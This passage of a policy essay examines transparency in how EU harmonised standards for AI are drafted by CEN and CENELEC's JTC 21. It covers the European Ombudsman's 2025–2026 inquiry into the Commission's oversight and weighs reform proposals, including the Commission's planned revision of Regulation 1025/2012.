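The commercial argument for withholding a draft is reasonable, since CEN and CENELEC's members will later sell the finished text. The argument is much weaker for withholding the names of experts' employers, because disclosing them is unlikely to reduce sales. The Commission had earlier also mentioned data protection, which is a fair concern about publishing experts' names, but CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of experts from each company without naming anyone.

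Outsiders can still comment on a draft during the public enquiry. But they can't see the earlier versions or the reasons for changes, so they have to guess which objections to answer.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It repeated its call for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. It also wanted the Commission to make minutes and working documents accessible and to require consultants to name their clients.

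Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. She put 13 questions to the Commission in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She also asked to inspect documents, including the results of the Commission's interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content that standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". The Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with recent case law, including *James Elliott*, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

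In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted more responsibility. It recognised that it has a "central role" before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the standards bodies decide the technical content. This is a useful result of the inquiry because it makes it harder for the Commission to blame CEN and CENELEC alone if it cites an inadequate standard.

The Commission conceded much less on the expert-group rules. It warned that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers from JTC 21, and argued that expert groups do a different job because they help officials prepare laws and policies. It also said that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations responsible for their own internal rules.

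The last two arguments are not very persuasive. An expert group's advice has no legal effect by itself, while a cited standard shifts the burden of proof when an authority investigates a product. If anything, that is a reason for more openness about who wrote the standard. The EU can also set conditions for CEN and CENELEC even though they are private bodies. Regulation 1025/2012 already requires them to publish a work programme and report on stakeholder participation.

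By April 2026 the Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the drafting of the standards and promotes inclusiveness. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency, and arranged for her staff to discuss this with Commission officials.

She closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that:

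- the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable;
- it subjects the standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them;
- it is working to increase civil society's participation.

She therefore found no maladministration. But she stressed the importance of transparency in designing measures that play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies' procedures more open, and suggested several ways to do this. Her office put the request for transparency first when it announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

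The decision is good evidence that the Commission's review is more than a formality, because the Ombudsman could inspect documents that outsiders can't. It is much weaker evidence that the standards will protect people, because an ombudsman examines whether an institution behaved properly, not whether a hiring standard tolerates too much bias. When she decided the case, the Commission had cited only one standard, EN 18286, and had done so six weeks earlier.

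Her suggestions aren't binding, and the Commission can do little more than encourage CEN and CENELEC unless it has or gets a legal power to insist. Any stronger duty would probably require a change in the law.

### What would reform change?

In *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024), written before the AI Act was final, the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC recommend that harmonised standards should not define or interpret ethical values or fundamental rights, or cover matters that belong to employers and trade unions. Under their proposal, the Commission would also need an opinion from its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an independent body that checks the quality of its impact assessments, before proposing a law that relies on standards. The board would check whether the law was precise enough to avoid delegating political decisions to standards bodies.

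The proposal addresses the vagueness of the AI Act's requirements. With a strict board, legislators might have had to specify in the Act how to measure unequal treatment in hiring. They are the right people to decide this, but the negotiations would have taken longer. Parliament and governments also know less than JTC 21 about testing software, and they would find it harder to correct a measure that proved misleading.

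The ban on interpreting fundamental rights would also be hard to apply, because almost any test of a hiring tool affects who gets a fair chance at a job. The ban would leave JTC 21 with very little to write if interpreted broadly, and would change little if interpreted narrowly. Yeung and Shaw's proposal for a separate track for contested standards faces much the same problem.

A more practical proposal, from ANEC and BEUC, is to replace the outside consultants with a Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission, made up of experts from many disciplines. For AI, the Commission has already taken a step in this direction by using its own staff. Adding people who know discrimination law would fill the most obvious gap. This would take some time, but it needn't delay citation much if they read the drafts early, as the current reviewers do.

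Wider use of common specifications would make the Commission, a publicly accountable body, responsible for the difficult choices. However, the Commission would need to find the technical expertise that companies now supply, and common specifications aren't necessarily faster to produce. EU medical device law required them for products such as coloured contact lenses and dermal fillers by May 2021, after an earlier postponement, but the Commission didn't adopt them until December 2022. Common specifications also have critics outside industry. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, published a critical assessment of them in October 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

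The Commission's own plan is to revise Regulation 1025/2012. It announced the proposal on 6 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The table lists the proposal's main measures, as EUbusiness describes them, and their possible drawbacks.

| Measure | Weakness it addresses | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer deadlines | Late standards | Less time to resolve objections |
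| Interim documents that support conformity | Firms have nothing to follow while they wait | Firms may rely on a text that later proves inadequate |
| Common specifications as a "targeted fallback" | The Commission has no clear alternative when standards fail | Officials need technical expertise |
| Specifications and technical help from other organisations | Too few experts | Less control over who writes the text |
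| Stronger duties on participation and representation | Industry's advantage | More people to consult, so possibly slower drafting |
| Transparency and accountability requirements | Outsiders can't see who influences a standard | Some administrative work, and perhaps fewer willing experts |
| Free access through dedicated repositories | Readers have to buy a standard or request a copy | Lower sales income for standards bodies |

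Transparency looks like the best option because publishing who employs each expert would take little time and exclude nobody. It wouldn't make a standard stricter by itself, but consumer groups and journalists could check whether seven apparently independent delegates worked for the same company. The benefit will depend on whether the final rules require standards bodies to publish affiliations and working documents, or only more general reports.

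The measures to speed up standardisation carry more risk. An interim document could help a small maker of hiring software that would otherwise pay lawyers to guess what Article 10 requires. But the firm might build its product around a bias test that the full standard later drops. If the interim document had received less scrutiny than a normal standard, job applicants would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. Bringing in other organisations could ease the shortage of experts, but if the safeguards were weak, it would also give large companies another place to promote their preferred wording.

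The proposal also includes a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation, as Adach reports. These could give the Commission more expertise of its own if they have enough staff.

EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) includes a warning from SMEunited, an association of small firms, that the proposal risks reducing these firms' role to supporting EU legislation. In December, SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small firms. Better representation might lead to standards that a company with 15 employees can afford to follow. It would help job applicants less, because their interests can conflict with a small software company's as much as with a large one's.

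The new rules will probably come too late for most of the first AI standards. They are more likely to affect later revisions and any standard for general-purpose AI models.
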